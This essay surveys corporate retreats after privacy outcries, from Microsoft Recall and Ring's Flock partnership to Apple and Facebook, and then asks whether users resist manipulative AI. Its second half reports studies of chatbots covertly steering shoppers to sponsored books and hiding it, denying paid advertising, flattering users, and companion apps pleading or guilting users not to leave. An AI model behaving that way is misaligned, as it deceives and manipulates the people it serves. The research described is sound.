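Meta kept selling its camera glasses through the backlash of 2026, but other companies have withdrawn or changed a product within weeks of a protest, in one case within days. Some of these retreats may have had other causes, and some of the products later came back.

### Microsoft Recall

On May 20, 2024, Microsoft announced Recall, a Windows feature that takes a picture of the screen every few seconds. AI on the computer analyses the pictures, so a user who forgot where they saw a blue sofa last week can search for it. Microsoft planned to release Recall on June 18 with a new class of laptops, Copilot+ PCs, and to have it on by default.

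Security researchers found ways around Recall's protections within days, according to The Record's *Microsoft reverses course, makes Recall feature opt-in only after security backlash*. Microsoft had stressed that Recall's screenshots never left the computer, but a criminal who got malware onto the computer could copy them, including screenshots of messages the user had since deleted. Researchers released a tool, Total Recall, that extracted and displayed the screenshots. Privacy activists also objected, Senator Ron Wyden called the feature spyware, and Windows Central reported concerns at Britain's data protection regulator.

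Many people presumably found it creepy that a computer would watch everything they did. Microsoft could have reassured them about that, but it was much harder to reassure people about a flaw that anyone could check by running a free program.

On June 7, 18 days after the announcement, Microsoft made Recall opt-in, added encryption and required users to confirm their identity before searching the pictures. On June 13 it postponed the general release and said volunteer testers would get Recall first. Microsoft's *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024) contains both announcements. The laptops went on sale without Recall, which ABC News' *Microsoft delays controversial AI Recall feature on new Windows computers* calls a flagship feature.

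Microsoft acknowledged "a clear signal" from people who wanted better safeguards and an easier choice about whether to use Recall. No customer had Recall yet, so weak sales can't explain the retreat. The effect of the outcry is harder to separate from that of official pressure. Microsoft had recently promised to put security first after several serious breaches and a government inquiry, and its president was due to testify before a US House committee on June 13, the day the company postponed Recall. The US government is also a large Microsoft customer.

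Microsoft didn't need to turn Recall off by default to fix the security flaw, so that change suggests it was also responding to people who didn't want the feature at all.

Microsoft eventually released Recall to testers on November 22, 2024, according to its *Previewing Recall with Click to Do on Copilot+ PCs with Windows Insiders* (2024). The general release began on April 25, 2025, about ten months late, and Europe was to follow later that year. Users could now remove Recall completely, according to Microsoft's *Copilot+ PCs are the most performant Windows PCs ever built* (2025). Copilot+ PCs had gone on sale without Recall and made up 15% of premium-priced laptops sold in the United States in the 2024 holiday quarter.

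Turning Recall off by default probably protected more people than delaying its release did. GeekWire's *One year after its rocky launch, Microsoft's Windows Recall still raises security* (2026) reports that fewer than 10% of Windows 11 computers could run Recall in April 2026. Recall needed special hardware from the start, so the outcry didn't cause that limit. If a fifth of the owners of those computers turned it on, Recall would be running on fewer than 2% of Windows 11 computers. That share could have been several times higher if Microsoft had left it on by default.

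The changes didn't end the security complaints. Eleven days before the general release, the University of Pennsylvania urged its administrators to disable Recall. In 2026 Alexander Hagenah, who had broken into the original version, published a tool that copies Recall's screenshots after the user has logged in. Microsoft replied that the tool doesn't bypass any security boundary, according to The BL:UF's *Microsoft Rebuilt Windows Recall After a Security Disaster*.

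According to unnamed sources in Windows Central's *You won*, Microsoft believes Recall has failed in its current form and is looking for ways to develop the idea, perhaps under another name. If Microsoft does believe this, privacy may not be the only reason. In Engadget's *Microsoft's Recall and improved Windows search start rolling out*, a reviewer found that Recall mostly worked but added little to using Windows.

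In October 2026 journalists discovered that Microsoft was testing Context Vault, an app that makes a searchable memory only from things the user chooses to save. TechRadar's *'Literally never in my life wanted a tool like Recall'* describes the first reactions as rather negative. The app isn't more private than Recall in every respect, because it can use AI models in the cloud, while Recall does its processing on the computer. Huculak (2026), in *Microsoft's Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs*, found no evidence that the app will replace Recall. A German report from November, *Windows 11* (2026), suggests that Microsoft plans to change Recall and then offer it more widely.

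The outcry didn't stop other companies from building similar products. In August 2026 OpenAI released Computer History, which lets ChatGPT learn from what people do on their Macs. It records clicks, typing and switches between apps instead of taking screenshots, according to Windows Central's *Mac users can now let ChatGPT remember their computer activity*. But a log of typing can be as revealing as screenshots. OpenAI left the feature off by default, possibly because of the outcry against Microsoft.

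### The lost dog and the police cameras

Amazon's Ring sells doorbells and security cameras. In October 2025 it announced a partnership with Flock Safety, which supplies American police with cameras that read number plates. The partnership would have let officers using Flock's software ask Ring owners near a crime for video, which the owners could decline to send, according to Engadget's *Ring calls off partnership with police surveillance provider Flock Safety*.

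On February 8, 2026, Ring advertised a different feature, Search Party, during the Super Bowl. The owner of a lost dog uploads a photo, and AI looks for the dog in video from the neighbours' cameras. The ad showed cameras tracking a dog through a neighbourhood. Many viewers called it sinister and asked whether Ring would track people next, according to Fortune's *Amazon's Ring decides maybe partnering with a police surveillance firm* (2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and Senator Edward Markey also criticised Ring's face recognition. BGR's *Ring Cancels Flock Safety Partnership Following Public Boycott* reports that some customers returned their cameras for refunds.

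Four days after the ad, Ring kept Search Party but cancelled its link with Flock, which had nothing to do with the ad. *How Ring's Super Bowl LX Ad Sparked a Privacy Firestorm*, by PeakMetrics, which sells media monitoring, found that by February 9 and 10 people were discussing Flock more than the ad. Commentators had connected Ring's cameras with police access and with the federal immigration agency ICE. The link with Flock had become the main target of the protest the ad started by the time Ring cancelled it, which may explain Ring's choice.

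Ring (2026) gave a different reason, saying the link would have needed "significantly more time and resources than anticipated". In *An Update on Ring Partnership* (2026), Flock Safety instead attributed the decision to months of talks with customers, public officials and communities. *Markey Statement on End of Amazon Ring and Flock Partnership* (2026) credited both Markey's own oversight and the backlash.

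The reasons both companies gave may be true. If the work had proved expensive, the plan may have been barely worth continuing, and a few days of bad publicity could have been enough to end it. But it is hard to believe that the outcry played no part, since Ring had worked on the link for four months and cancelled it in the week the protest peaked.

Ring's founder, Jamie Siminoff, doubted that much of the population shared the anger on social media, according to *Cities join Amazon in cutting ties with license-plate reader Flock* (Gioino, 2026). If he is right, a fairly small group stopped the plan, which couldn't happen if companies responded only to lost sales.

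Siminoff also told pogueman, in *The Ring Super Bowl Ad*, that Ring had announced Search Party in September 2025 and emailed tens of millions of customers about it several times without any pushback. Many of those customers may not have read the emails, and the Super Bowl audience was far larger. Still, a feature that had drawn almost no reaction when Ring described it provoked a national protest once Ring showed it at work.

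Ring gave up very little. No customer video had ever gone to Flock, and police can still ask owners for footage through Community Requests, the feature that Flock would have joined. Ring had closed an earlier tool for such requests in January 2024, after years of criticism, but that success for protesters was temporary because Ring launched Community Requests about 20 months later.

Search Party is also still available, and owners can switch it off. Congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi wrote to Ring about it in late February, according to his office's *Krishnamoorthi Raises Alarm Over Ring's New AI "Search Party" Feature* (2026). A class action over Familiar Faces, which recognises visitors, followed in June, according to Hale's *Ring has been collecting visitor's facial biometrics without consent* (2026).

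Ring later made a change that could matter more than the cancelled link. In August it announced that a new form of encryption would become the default worldwide, according to Wilmot (2026) in *Ring is changing how it protects your security camera footage*. Ring deletes its copy of the keys to a video after 24 hours, and after that only the customer's devices hold them. For customers who use the system, Ring says it can't give police any video, even in response to a warrant. The outcry may have encouraged the change to encryption, but Ring could have had other reasons. Ring has also kept adding cameras, including a drone that flies around the house and should ship in January 2027, according to Gil (2026) in *Amazon's New Ring Security Cameras Can Fly Around Your House*.

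### Cities that dropped Flock

Flock lost more from the wider protest than Ring did, because its customers include city governments that answer to voters. Gioino's article links cancelled Flock contracts to the Super Bowl ad, but its count of at least 30 cities starts at the beginning of 2025, more than a year before the ad, so some cities cancelled for other reasons. The mayor of Flagstaff, Arizona, cited "community outrage". Santa Cruz, California, ended its contract after learning that Flock's system had let police outside the state search its data, in breach of state law.

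The cancellations accelerated. In July the Los Angeles police dropped Flock, and the American Civil Liberties Union counted more than 55 localities that had ended contracts in a year over worries about access by federal immigration officials (Curl, 2026, *LAPD Drops Flock Safety Contract as Backlash Against AI Surveillance Grows Nationwide*). The campaign group Secure Justice counted 214 cities and counties that had left Flock since 2021, 90 of them in August 2026 (TechSpot, 2026, *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace*). The peak came six months after the ad, so the immigration crackdown is more likely than the ad to be the main cause.

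Flock operates in more than 5,000 cities, so by August about 4% of its customers had left. The share of revenue lost may have been larger, since a contract with Los Angeles is worth more than one with a small town. On December 3, The Phoenix Focal's *Flock Safety Cuts 28% of Workforce as Cities Cancel Surveillance Contracts* (2026) reported heavy layoffs at Flock. However, The Phoenix Focal is a small local outlet, and the layoffs may partly reflect Flock's shift towards drones.

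Tempe, Arizona, turned off its 33 Flock cameras, which read number plates, and said it would not hire a replacement, according to Centers (2026), in *Cities are kicking out Flock. The surveillance might be here to stay*. Other cities switched to rival suppliers that privacy experts consider no better, according to Diaz (2026), in *As Flock battles public scrutiny, other police surveillance companies see an opening*. Flock lost those cities as customers because of the outcry, but their residents' cars are still under surveillance.

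### Four older retreats

In April 1990 the software company Lotus and the credit bureau Equifax announced Marketplace: Households, a set of compact discs for small businesses that wanted mailing lists. The discs held the names, addresses, estimated incomes and buying habits of about 120 million Americans. Critics spread the news by email and on early online forums, and about 30,000 people, or one in 4,000 of those listed, asked Lotus to remove their names. Lotus couldn't remove anyone from discs it had already sold. The companies cancelled the product in January 1991, before it went on sale. Large companies could already buy similar lists, and the cancellation didn't end that trade.

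inBloom, a non-profit organisation with about $100 million from the Gates Foundation and the Carnegie Corporation, began in early 2013 to store school records for American states and districts. Parents worried about who would see details such as disabilities and punishments. No hacker had stolen any data, but one state after another withdrew. New York passed a law in 2014 that stopped its education department from using such a service, and inBloom announced three weeks later that it would close. The parents weren't inBloom's customers and couldn't have boycotted it, but they could put pressure on the states that were. Schools went on sharing pupils' data with individual software companies.

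Apple announced in August 2021 that iPhones would check photos for known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to its iCloud storage. The phone would reduce each photo to a short code and compare it with codes from a database of known images. After about 30 matches, Apple staff would look at the photos. Child protection groups welcomed the plan. Security researchers and civil liberties groups warned that governments could make Apple search for other things, such as political images. Within two weeks, researchers had created harmless pictures that produced the same code as unrelated ones. Apple said the final version would have further checks, but postponed the plan after four weeks and abandoned it in December 2022. It went ahead with a related feature that warns children about nude pictures in messages, but without the planned notifications to parents of younger children.

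In November 2021, Facebook announced that it would close its face recognition system, which it had used for more than ten years, and delete the face data of more than a billion people. More than a third of its daily users had turned the feature on. Privacy groups had objected for years without stopping it in the United States, but Illinois had an unusual 2008 law that requires companies to get written consent before they collect face data. The law lets people sue for $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one, so every million users in Illinois could have cost Facebook $1 billion to $5 billion. Facebook settled a class action for $650 million, and a judge approved the settlement about nine months before the closure.

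Facebook attributed the closure to growing public concern and unclear rules, but it also faced a scandal over documents leaked by a former employee. We can't tell how much each contributed. Still, the law gave a state with less than 4% of Americans influence far beyond its share of Facebook's users, and the company changed the product worldwide. The retreat was temporary. In 2024 Meta began testing face recognition to detect scam ads that use celebrities' pictures, and in 2026 it reportedly planned to add face recognition to its glasses.

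### WhatsApp's new terms

In January 2021 WhatsApp, the messaging service owned by Facebook, told users to accept new terms by February 8 or lose access. The terms mainly concerned messages to businesses. Encryption still prevented Facebook from reading private messages, but many people thought the new terms would let it do so. WhatsApp had been sharing some other data with Facebook since 2016.

Users rushed to rivals. Sensor Tower counted about 7.5 million installations of Signal, a more private messaging app, in five days, 43 times as many as in the previous week. Telegram said it gained 25 million users in three days. WhatsApp postponed the deadline to May 15 and later dropped its threat to cut people off, but it kept the terms.

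Those gains were huge for Signal but small next to WhatsApp's roughly 2 billion users. Telegram's 25 million new users equalled about 1.25% of that number, and Signal's 7.5 million less than 0.4%. Many of these people probably kept WhatsApp, since a messaging app is useless to someone whose friends are all on another one. WhatsApp might have grown faster without the outcry, but it still grew, and in 2025 Meta said it had more than 3 billion monthly users. India's competition authority fined Meta about $25 million over the terms in 2024, more than three years after they took effect.

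### The cases compared

| Case | Who objected | What the company gave up | Time to retreat | What came back or stayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lotus Marketplace, 1991 | People on the discs, privacy activists | The whole product | 9 months from announcement | Similar mailing lists stayed on sale |
| inBloom, 2014 | Parents, then states | The whole service | 14 months from launch | Schools kept sharing data with software companies |
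| WhatsApp, 2021 | Users | A deadline and a threat | Under 2 weeks from the notice | The terms took effect in May 2021 |
| Apple photo scanning, 2021–2022 | Researchers, civil liberties groups | The scanning | 4 weeks to postpone, 16 months to abandon | Nudity warnings for children |
| Facebook face recognition, 2021 | Privacy groups, users in Illinois | The system and its face data | Over 10 years from launch | Limited uses from 2024 |
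| Microsoft Recall, 2024 | Researchers, activists, a senator | Being on by default, the release date | 18 days to opt-in, 24 to postponement | Released as opt-in in April 2025 |
| Ring and Flock, 2026 | Viewers, activists, a senator | A planned link | 4 days from the ad | Search Party and Community Requests |

Google Glass isn't in the table because poor value for money alone could explain its withdrawal. After the 2006 protest against News Feed, Facebook made concessions but kept the feature, much as WhatsApp did after the protest against its terms.

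### What the retreats share

Leaving out WhatsApp, four of the six retreats involved products that the company hadn't released. inBloom had barely begun, and only Facebook withdrew something that many people were using. A company can drop a plan without losing existing income or annoying customers who like the feature. Ring is the best test of this, because a single week's protest threatened both a planned link and a working feature, and Ring dropped only the link. But Apple released its nudity warnings despite criticism, so protesters can't count on stopping a product just because it is still a plan.

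In every case, the intrusion was easy to picture, such as a stranger looking through family photos or a computer watching its user. The same was true of Search Party and the WhatsApp terms, although people were mistaken about WhatsApp. An intrusion that is easy to picture seems to help start an outcry, as it did with the Super Bowl ad, but this doesn't explain why only some companies retreat. It may also direct protest at the wrong thing. A company sharing location data with brokers is harder to picture than a camera, but the sharing may harm people more.

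Experts demonstrated specific technical flaws in Microsoft's Recall and Apple's matching software, and both companies postponed their plans within a month. But Ring retreated faster without any such demonstration, and the campaigns against inBloom and Facebook didn't center on a flaw. Demonstrating a flaw can also limit what protesters win, because a company that fixes it can present the objection as settled even if many people never wanted the product.

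Except for inBloom, whose only service was storing records, none of the companies that retreated seems to have given up much revenue. Apple didn't sell photo scanning, Facebook's ads didn't depend on recognising faces, and Copilot+ PCs sold without Recall. WhatsApp's new terms, by contrast, supported its plan to earn money from businesses. It is plausible that companies retreat more readily when little revenue is at stake, but this is hard to test fairly because a feature looks unimportant once a company has dropped it. Microsoft's chief executive had presented Recall as a big step forward less than a month before the company postponed it.

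These cases suggest that public outcry alone can stop a planned product, but that removing one already in use usually also takes a law or the loss of large buyers. inBloom collapsed because states left, the Illinois law made Facebook's face recognition expensive, and city councils ended the Flock contracts. Lotus and Apple seem to have dropped their plans because of outcry alone.

If that is right, protesters will find it hard to stop AI features delivered by software update. Microsoft's critics had four weeks between announcement and release because the company was waiting for new laptops to ship. A company that adds a feature to an existing chatbot or speaker can announce it and have millions of people using it the same day. Amazon did something similar when it switched Prime members to Alexa+ without asking them.

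### Outcries that nobody remembers

We can't tell from these cases how often outcry works, because companies' retreats make news and end up in histories of privacy, while few people remember a petition that a company ignored. Suppose companies retreated after 20 of 200 outcries, a success rate of 10%. If people remember half of the retreats but only one in 20 of the failures, they will recall ten successes and nine failures, and conclude that outcry works more than half the time.

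The same problem affects any list of what the successful protests have in common. Most of the retreats here involved unreleased products, but perhaps most failed protests did too, in which case protesting before release gives no advantage. The failed protests against Search Party and WhatsApp provide some contrast, but two cases are too few to settle this, and the WhatsApp case is famous because so many people protested.

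In a fairer test, researchers would choose the cases before they knew the outcomes. They could take every consumer AI feature that the big companies announced in one year, record which ones drew organised objections in the first month, and check two years later what had happened to each. They would need to include the features that drew no objections, because companies drop many of those too. If companies abandoned 15% of the features that drew objections and 12% of the rest, outcry would explain very few of the withdrawals.

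A study of public outcry over AI products should record changed defaults as well as cancellations. Microsoft eventually released Recall, but it is now off by default, so people who buy a Copilot+ PC and ignore the feature have no Recall screenshots for a thief to steal. A researcher who counted only cancellations would miss this change and class Recall as a failure for its critics.

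## Whether users resist manipulative AI

The people who protested against Recall and Search Party knew what they were objecting to. Someone steered by manipulative AI may not, because it works in ways that users don't notice or would reject on reflection. For users to hold it back themselves, they have to notice the influence, dislike it, have an alternative and be able to leave. The share of users who leave because of it is then

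*N* × *D* × *A* × *L*

where *N* is the share who notice, *D* the share of those who mind enough to act, *A* the share of those with an acceptable alternative, and *L* the share of those who actually go. If each is one half, one user in 16 leaves. If only a tenth notice, it is one in 80, however strongly the others would have objected.

People don't always have to notice for themselves, though. A screenshot or a newspaper story can raise *N* for millions of users overnight.

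### Noticing

The classic experiment, reported in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2021), used an ordinary web form to study designs meant to confuse or manipulate users. Nearly 2,000 American adults were offered a dubious identity-theft protection plan. One group could accept or decline. A second group, shown a mildly manipulative version, could accept at once but had to click through further options to refuse. A third group, shown an aggressive version, also had to sit through screens about identity theft and answer a confusingly worded question. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*, participants believed their own money was at stake, though no one was charged.

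In slides presented to California's privacy regulator, the CPPA (2022), Strahilevitz reported sign-up rates of 11% for the plain offer, 26% for the mild version and 42% for the aggressive one. The aggressive version made people angry, while the mild one caused little backlash. If people who quit the experiment count as refusals, the rates are 11%, 25% and 37%, which implies that more than a tenth of the aggressive group quit. A company that wants to keep its customers therefore has good reason to choose the mild version, which still more than doubled sign-ups.

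A chatbot can word its influence differently for each person, which makes it harder for critics to document than a web form that looks the same to everyone. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500, using either a search page or a chatbot that ran on one of five leading AI models. The researchers secretly made a random fifth of the books "sponsored", so someone unaffected by the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

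| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose one | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the share of the books a person named as promoted that were in fact promoted. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

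Compared with neutral descriptions, the chatbot's persuasion changed the choices of at least 34 in 100 people. Only 22 in 100 reported any bias, so the chatbot must have steered at least 12 in 100 without their noticing. When it tried to hide its persuasion, 15 in 100 reported bias, only slightly more than the 10 in 100 who suspected bias in the neutral descriptions, according to the published figures.

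Most people still picked a sponsored book when it was labelled, although the researchers had expected the labels to work. The share who did so was 61.2% without labels and 55.5% with them, a drop that could be chance. The two figures also come from separate studies, run about two weeks apart. But the margin of error allows for a reduction of around 12 points, so labels may do some good.

One reason people missed the persuasion is that much of it worked by making the alternatives less appealing. The chatbots described other books more flatly and with more caveats, which was a better predictor than praise of whether people chose a sponsored book. This is harder for shoppers to discount than a gushing recommendation, because they can't easily tell that the other books deserved more enthusiasm.

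People have little reason to be on guard when choosing a $7 book, and they might be warier about a mortgage. But everyone in the study had agreed to take part in research involving deception, which should have made them more suspicious than ordinary shoppers.

An earlier experiment with older models, *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), found much the same problem with labels. In it, 179 people used a chatbot for everyday tasks, with or without product placements in its answers. About half of those shown a "sponsored" label didn't notice it. With the better of two models, people rated answers containing unlabelled ads as more credible than answers without ads, and some mistook the advertisers' links for sources. Once they learned about the ads, many called them manipulative. The groups had only about 30 people each, so the ratings are less reliable than the comments.

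Some participants tried to check by asking the chatbot. One reported that it had denied being paid to advertise: "It LIED to me." Users can do better by changing what they ask for. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier test in which most of 23 models, when gently nudged, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. It reports that a user can defeat such recommendations in twelve models with a prompt of about thirty tokens (a sentence or two), though users have a reason to type it only if they already suspect the chatbot.

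### The ads ChatGPT actually shows

ChatGPT's real ads are much tamer than the ones in these experiments. In May 2026, they could appear below answers for users of the free version and the cheap Go plan, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026). OpenAI says it labels the ads, separates them from the answers and doesn't let them influence what the answers say. A study described by Search Engine Land found ads on 26% of commercial prompts, but only 3.63% of the advertisers were also cited. That fits OpenAI's account, although citation counts wouldn't show whether ads slightly biased the wording.

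Some users objected to ads in ChatGPT. A Reddit commenter quoted in The New Republic's *AI Is Going to Revolutionize Advertising in the Worst Imaginable Way* wrote, "RIP ChatGPT." Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* found that most of its panel would tolerate ads in return for free access, though they disliked ads that blur the line between information and promotion. ChatGPT kept growing as the ads spread, so any users who left were too few to stop its growth.

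Users who objected to ads in ChatGPT had alternatives. Two days before OpenAI announced the ads, Google said it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app, according to Fortune (2026). *ChatGPT Shows Ads* notes that OpenAI promised always to offer a plan without ads. But the $8 Go plan includes them, so an ad-free plan costs more than the $6.46 a month that the average user in Zou's study would pay to avoid sponsored answers.

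Not everyone can afford to pay. Emma Lurie and three colleagues created 91 simulated accounts to study who sees ChatGPT's ads, and found that lower-income profiles were more likely to see them, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. No single user could have discovered this, since each sees only their own account.

Users may also be resisting the ads by ignoring them. Rijo (2026) estimates in *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads* that, at Google's rate of return, a click on a ChatGPT ad is worth about $0.26 to an advertiser. One known account paid $1.72 per click. Poor matching could explain the weak returns just as well, since in one case ChatGPT showed an ad for a clothes shop after a question about dating apps. Osmundson (2026) also warns advertisers in *ChatGPT Ads Are Growing Fast* that comparisons with Google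 Search can mislead.

If returns on separate ads stay low, chatbot companies will be tempted to move the selling into the answer itself. In the bookshop experiment, persuasion had a large effect and placement alone had almost none. By ignoring separate ads, users could therefore make ads built into answers more attractive to companies. The field evidence so far covers only separate ads, and users' tolerance of those is weak evidence of how they would react to covert steering.

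### Flattery that users prefer

Users may also recognize that a chatbot is flattering them and like it. AI researchers call a chatbot's excessive agreement or flattery sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 AI models endorsed what the user had done 49% more often, on average, than people who had answered similar requests for advice. It also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that all of these posters were in the wrong, but the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases.

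Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. One version of the chatbot took their side and the other didn't. People who talked to the version that took their side were about 25% more convinced that they were right and about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers 9% higher, trusted it more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions.

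Many participants described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "honest". In another of the experiments, participants trusted a reply less when they believed it came from AI, but it influenced them just as much.

The comparison probably exaggerates how much people like flattery. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in an earlier version of the paper that they told the other chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Most people would rather return to a friend who agrees with them than to one who condemns them. People might like a balanced adviser best, but the experiment didn't include one. It also measured what people intended after a single conversation, and people could tire of flattery after a month.

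Even so, the results give little reason to expect users to punish this behaviour. Companies train chatbots partly on users' ratings, so if people rate flattery highly, training will produce more of it, even if nobody decides to manipulate them. Cheng and colleagues doubt that market forces alone will fix the problem.

### The two protests over GPT-4o

Users once objected to a chatbot's flattery. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and the chatbot began to praise almost anything. Users shared screenshots, including one in which it congratulated someone for stopping their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

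This is the best evidence that users can resist manipulation, and it happened impressively fast. But the circumstances were unusually favourable. The change was sudden, so people could compare the chatbot with the previous week's version. The flattery was also crude enough to look absurd in a screenshot. OpenAI later said that users in its small-scale tests had seemed to like the new version, while some expert testers had felt that it was slightly off. Users' individual reactions had helped get the update released, and OpenAI reversed it only after users began comparing their experiences in public. If OpenAI had increased the flattery a little each month, users might never have complained.

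The withdrawal didn't end sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues tested models between March and August 2025, which means much of the flattery they measured was the ordinary kind that caused no outcry.

Users have also protested the removal of an AI they were attached to. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, many people complained that the new model felt cold, and some said they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. People protested again when OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, although the company said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That share still amounts to several hundred thousand people.

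The users who missed GPT-4o weren't necessarily asking for flattery. Some preferred its writing or had built their work around it, and the version they missed was not the one OpenAI had withdrawn in April. But warmth and agreeableness were a large part of its appeal. A company that responds to protest will sometimes hear from users who want to keep a manipulative trait, as well as from those who want less of it.

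### Saying goodbye to a companion

Attachment matters most in companion apps, which offer an AI friend or partner. Many earn more the longer people stay. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six of them respond when a user says goodbye. An AI model played the user, chatted briefly and said it was leaving, 200 times per app. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies to the goodbye used guilt, pleading or similar tactics to keep the user there, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never used such tactics.

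Between 11.5% and 23.2% of real conversations with three other chatbots, including Flourish, contained a farewell. If that range also holds for the five apps, users would encounter one of these tactics in roughly 4% to 9% of conversations.

De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion replied with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative messages taken from the app tests. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one such exchange on an invented app and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using it.

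| The companion's reply | Average extra time | Intention to quit |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 46 |
| It has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 43 |
| It grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 74 |
| It demands an answer | 55 seconds | 60 |
| It says the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 48 |
| It says it exists only for the user | 42 seconds | 70 |

All five manipulative messages kept people in the conversation longer, but not because they were enjoying it. Of the people whose replies the researchers analysed, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving. Many were just being polite. When the AI described grabbing one person by the arm, that person offered to talk again after eight that evening.

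Compared with the neutral goodbye, even the most effective message extended a 15-minute conversation by less than a minute and a half on average, and people could end it at any time with a prominent button. One brief chat can't reproduce the influence a companion may have over someone who has confided in it for a year. When the companion app Replika removed erotic roleplay, some users reacted with something like grief, which suggests that long attachment makes switching much harder.

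Crude tactics such as pleading and grabbing raised the intention to quit by well over 20 points, and people also said they would warn others. De Freitas and colleagues mention that companion apps lose many of their users in the long run, so people evidently can leave, though boredom may explain most of those departures.

But the hint of "one more thing" kept people longest and didn't raise their intention to quit, even though they rated it as more manipulative than the neutral goodbye. A company that tested all six replies and kept whichever held users longest without driving them away would end up with this one, even if nobody there meant to manipulate anyone.

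### Where resistance stops

Users resist manipulation most effectively when it is sudden, crude and easy to show to other people. Their resistance got the April update withdrawn, and it gives companion apps a reason to drop the most desperate pleas. It should also deter companies from having a chatbot interrupt business advice to sell payday loans, as in one of Anthropic's commercials, because users would notice the sales pitch and could switch to a rival within a minute.

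User resistance is much weaker when a chatbot describes one product warmly and another flatly, or agrees with its user slightly too often. Few users notice (*N* is low), and those who do may like it or not mind. Telling people afterwards helps only a little. In the bookshop experiment, participants could swap their book for a dollar, and about a third kept the book. After participants learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept their book. The share hardly changed among those who had used the search page.

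User pressure can also change the form of manipulation without reducing it. If companies drop the tactics that anger people, the remaining ones will be those people overlook or enjoy, and complaints may fall while the influence stays the same. Similarly, hiding data collection makes a product less creepy without making it more private. Someone outside the company would have to test the product to find out whether the influence had fallen, as Lurie and colleagues did with ChatGPT's ads.

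### What Article 5 forbids

A law can cover people who never notice anything. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI since February 2, 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ban has several conditions, and a system must meet all of them:

- It uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
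- Their aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- People therefore take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban on manipulative AI can apply even if a company never meant to distort anyone's behaviour, as long as its AI has that effect. A related ban covers AI that exploits people's vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both bans require significant harm.

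The last condition, significant harm, excludes much of what the experiments measured. A chatbot that secretly steers shoppers towards sponsored books probably meets the other conditions, but buying the wrong $7 novel isn't significant harm. The Act's preamble adds that common and lawful advertising practices are not in themselves manipulative. A companion that delays an adult by 80 seconds would also fall short, but one that pleads every night with a lonely 14-year-old might meet the condition, especially as the preamble says that harm can accumulate over time. Flattery is harder to classify because it can emerge from training on users' ratings, and lawyers could dispute whether that makes it "purposefully" manipulative.

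Ordinary consumer law covers some of the smaller cases. EU rules on unfair commercial practices already forbid companies to present paid promotion as neutral information, and a regulator doesn't have to prove significant harm. If OpenAI sold places in ChatGPT's answers without disclosing it, those rules would be the more obvious ones to apply.

Enforcement of Article 5 of the EU AI Act started slowly. Penalties could not be imposed until August 2025, and many member states missed that month's deadline for appointing the authorities responsible for them. By the end of the year, no authority had announced a fine for manipulation under the Act. Italy's privacy regulator fined Replika's developer €5 million in 2025, but under data protection law, for failings that included inadequate age checks.

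Regulators also have trouble detecting manipulation, since users who don't notice it won't file complaints. A single conversation rarely proves anything, because a sponsored book that a chatbot recommends may really be the best choice. Salvi and colleagues could detect the steering only by comparing people whose chatbot had been instructed to persuade with people who used the same chatbot without that instruction. Outsiders usually can't run that test on a commercial product, but a company that tries out two versions on its users already has the results, and a regulator could demand them.
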